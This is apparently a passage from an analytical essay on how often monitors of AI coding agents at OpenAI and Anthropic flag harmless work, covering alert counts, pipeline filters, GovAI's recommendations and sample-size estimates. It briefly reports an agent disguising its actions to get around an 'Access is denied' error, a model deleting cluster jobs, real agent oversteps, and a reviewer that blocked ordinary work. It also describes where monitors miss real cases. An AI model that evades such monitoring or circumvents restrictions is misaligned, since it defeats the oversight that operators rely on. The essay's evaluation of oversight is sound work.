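OpenAI also has a monitor that reads its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports what the company disclosed about it in March. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agent's reasoning and actions, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories. It gave none of the real trajectories the highest severity and rated about 1,000 conversations as moderate. Many of those conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system.

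The 1,000 alerts include the staged tests and some correct alerts, such as one for an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around the restriction by disguising its actions. Dividing 1,000 by, say, 20 million therefore doesn't give a false-positive rate of 0.005%. The count also leaves out any suspicious cases that the monitor rated below moderate, and a different definition of "moderate" would change it. Calculating an FPR would require OpenAI to publish how many alerts its reviewers judged to be false.

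The count still sets an upper limit on the FPR. Nearly all of the 20 million trajectories were presumably benign, so even if every moderate alert was false, the FPR at that severity would be about 0.005%. A small team can also handle seven alerts a day. But a monitor can have a low FPR and create little work either by being accurate or by flagging very little, and we can't tell which from the alert count.

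OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, along with some they hadn't. Employees may report only the obvious cases, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended work.

Trębacz and colleagues come closer to measuring an FPR for the Codex reviewer that acts before a command runs. Among requests that users had approved in March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% are false positives if the users were right, but they may have approved some harmful requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If, for example, 1 in 500 of the user-approved Codex requests was harmful and the reviewer caught 90% of those, correct rejections would account for 0.18 of the 0.9 percentage points.

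The flag rate in Anthropic's offline monitoring depends on which monitor and stage is measured. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview gives the share of internal traffic that each of two monitors flagged. The monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged 1.2%, and the one that also reads the input flagged 1%. A second stage removes 95% of the second monitor's flags, leaving about 0.05% of the traffic that monitor checked. Software then summarises the remaining cases and picks out the most worrying, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

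If most of that traffic is benign, 1% and 0.05% are both reasonable estimates of a false-positive rate, at different points in the same system. People read only as many items as they have time for, so an increase in odd but harmless work might leave the weekly count unchanged while pushing real problems further down the list, where they can be missed.

Anthropic's filtering of false positives has already removed some real cases. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the later stage focuses on more serious kinds of risk. Anthropic also updates these filters regularly without measuring what else they remove.

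### The case for realistic attacks

This gives some support to the view that concern about benign data is misplaced. An operator with full logs already has more records of ordinary agent work than it can read. False blocks are also easier to find than successful sabotage, because they leave a record and usually annoy a user, while sabotage may do neither.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues for better attacks when testing monitoring that happens after the fact. It explains that Anthropic and OpenAI test such monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. A high detection rate on those transcripts is informative only if they resemble what such an agent would do.

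GovAI also objects that a flag from the monitor is not yet a detection. Later filters can discard the transcript, and a human reviewer can misjudge it. It recommends that companies report

- how much of their agents' output they monitor, for each kind of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the delay between an attack and its detection

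A fifth recommendation is that the synthetic attacks should resemble real ones. None of the five recommendations is to report a false-positive rate. This omission is understandable for monitoring that blocks nothing, since a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the agent.

There is very little published evidence of the kind GovAI wants. Anthropic inserted five attack transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and four of them reached the end of its pipeline. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Auto mode's monitor missed 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts but 17% of the real oversteps, which suggests that synthetic attacks can make a monitor look better than it is. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

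The interval for the real oversteps is also wide, since nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%. Somebody noticed all 52, so the sample leaves out any kind of overstep that goes unnoticed. Anthropic would learn much more from another 50 well-documented oversteps than from another 10,000 ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's own traffic similarly contains too few dangerous cases, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones for their safety tests.

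GovAI's priorities are right for an operator that monitors its own staff's agents. Such an operator has plenty of real benign traffic and only has to label the part that the monitor flags, which takes some work. Realistic attacks are harder to obtain, because nobody has recordings of a capable agent trying to sabotage its developer.

However, realistic attacks need realistic benign work around them. Apollo Research put its attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic hid its five transcripts in a day of ordinary traffic. An attack in a tidy, staged session would be easier to notice than the same attack among failed commands and abandoned attempts. An operator can get realistic sessions from its logs, but most outside researchers can't.

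An outside evaluator checking whether a monitor blocks too much harmless work has to rely on staged runs, public recordings or the operator's own claims. Employees' sessions contain private code, and the operator may have no right to share its customers' sessions. Even Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. GovAI's recommendations would help outsiders judge detection, but not how a monitor treats legitimate work.

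An organisation about to deploy agents for the first time has no logs. A hospital that plans to let agents handle appointments, for example, can't look up how often its staff will make unusual requests. It could run the monitor for a few weeks without blocking anything and have people check the flags, but it would have to choose the first threshold using somebody else's benign data.

### When the agent or its users change

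Old logs can also become unrepresentative. A new agent model may carry out the same requests with different commands, and new users may make different requests. In Xiao's staged test, the guardrail's false-positive rate was more than four times as high for one agent model as for another at the same threshold.

Evidence from monitors in use is much weaker. The closest comes from Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview, where the share of internal traffic flagged by one monitor rose from 0.3% in the model's early deployment to 1% later. But Anthropic had meanwhile changed the monitor to reason before giving a verdict, which alone could have caused the rise. Running the old monitor on the later traffic would have shown whether the change in traffic also mattered. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a false-positive rate for an unchanged monitor before and after a change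 of agent or users.

A change to a monitor's instructions can cause false positives. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew new instructions for the Codex reviewer after four days, according to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) because the reviewer was blocking ordinary work.

Anthropic's 0.4% has probably changed since the original test. The August change brought in users who had never chosen auto mode, many of whom had settings that allowed far more than auto mode does. In June, about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command, or a rule almost equivalent to that. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so the monitor now reviews commands that used to run automatically. Most of these commands are probably harmless, and even if the false-positive rate per reviewed action stayed the same, more reviews would mean more false blocks in each session.

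Customers also change what counts as a false positive when they adjust a monitor, so no single rate can describe it for all of them. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, while some teams there made the monitor more or less permissive for their own work. Blocking an email is correct under the manager's rule but a false positive for a colleague who wants the agent to send it.

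Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has also extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), researchers were still reading about 50 trajectories a week that month. If that number stays the same as coverage grows, they will read fewer trajectories from each kind of work, and the weekly count won't show whether the false-positive rate has changed.

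An operator can check for such a change by running the same monitor at the same threshold on sessions from before and after the change, then having people judge the flagged actions in both sets. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the FPR from 0.4% to 0.8% would require about 5,800 independent actions from each period. The clustering assumed earlier (50 actions per session and a correlation of 0.05) raises this to about 20,000 actions, or 400 sessions, per period. Reviewers would have to judge only about 240 flagged benign actions across both sets, plus any correct flags.
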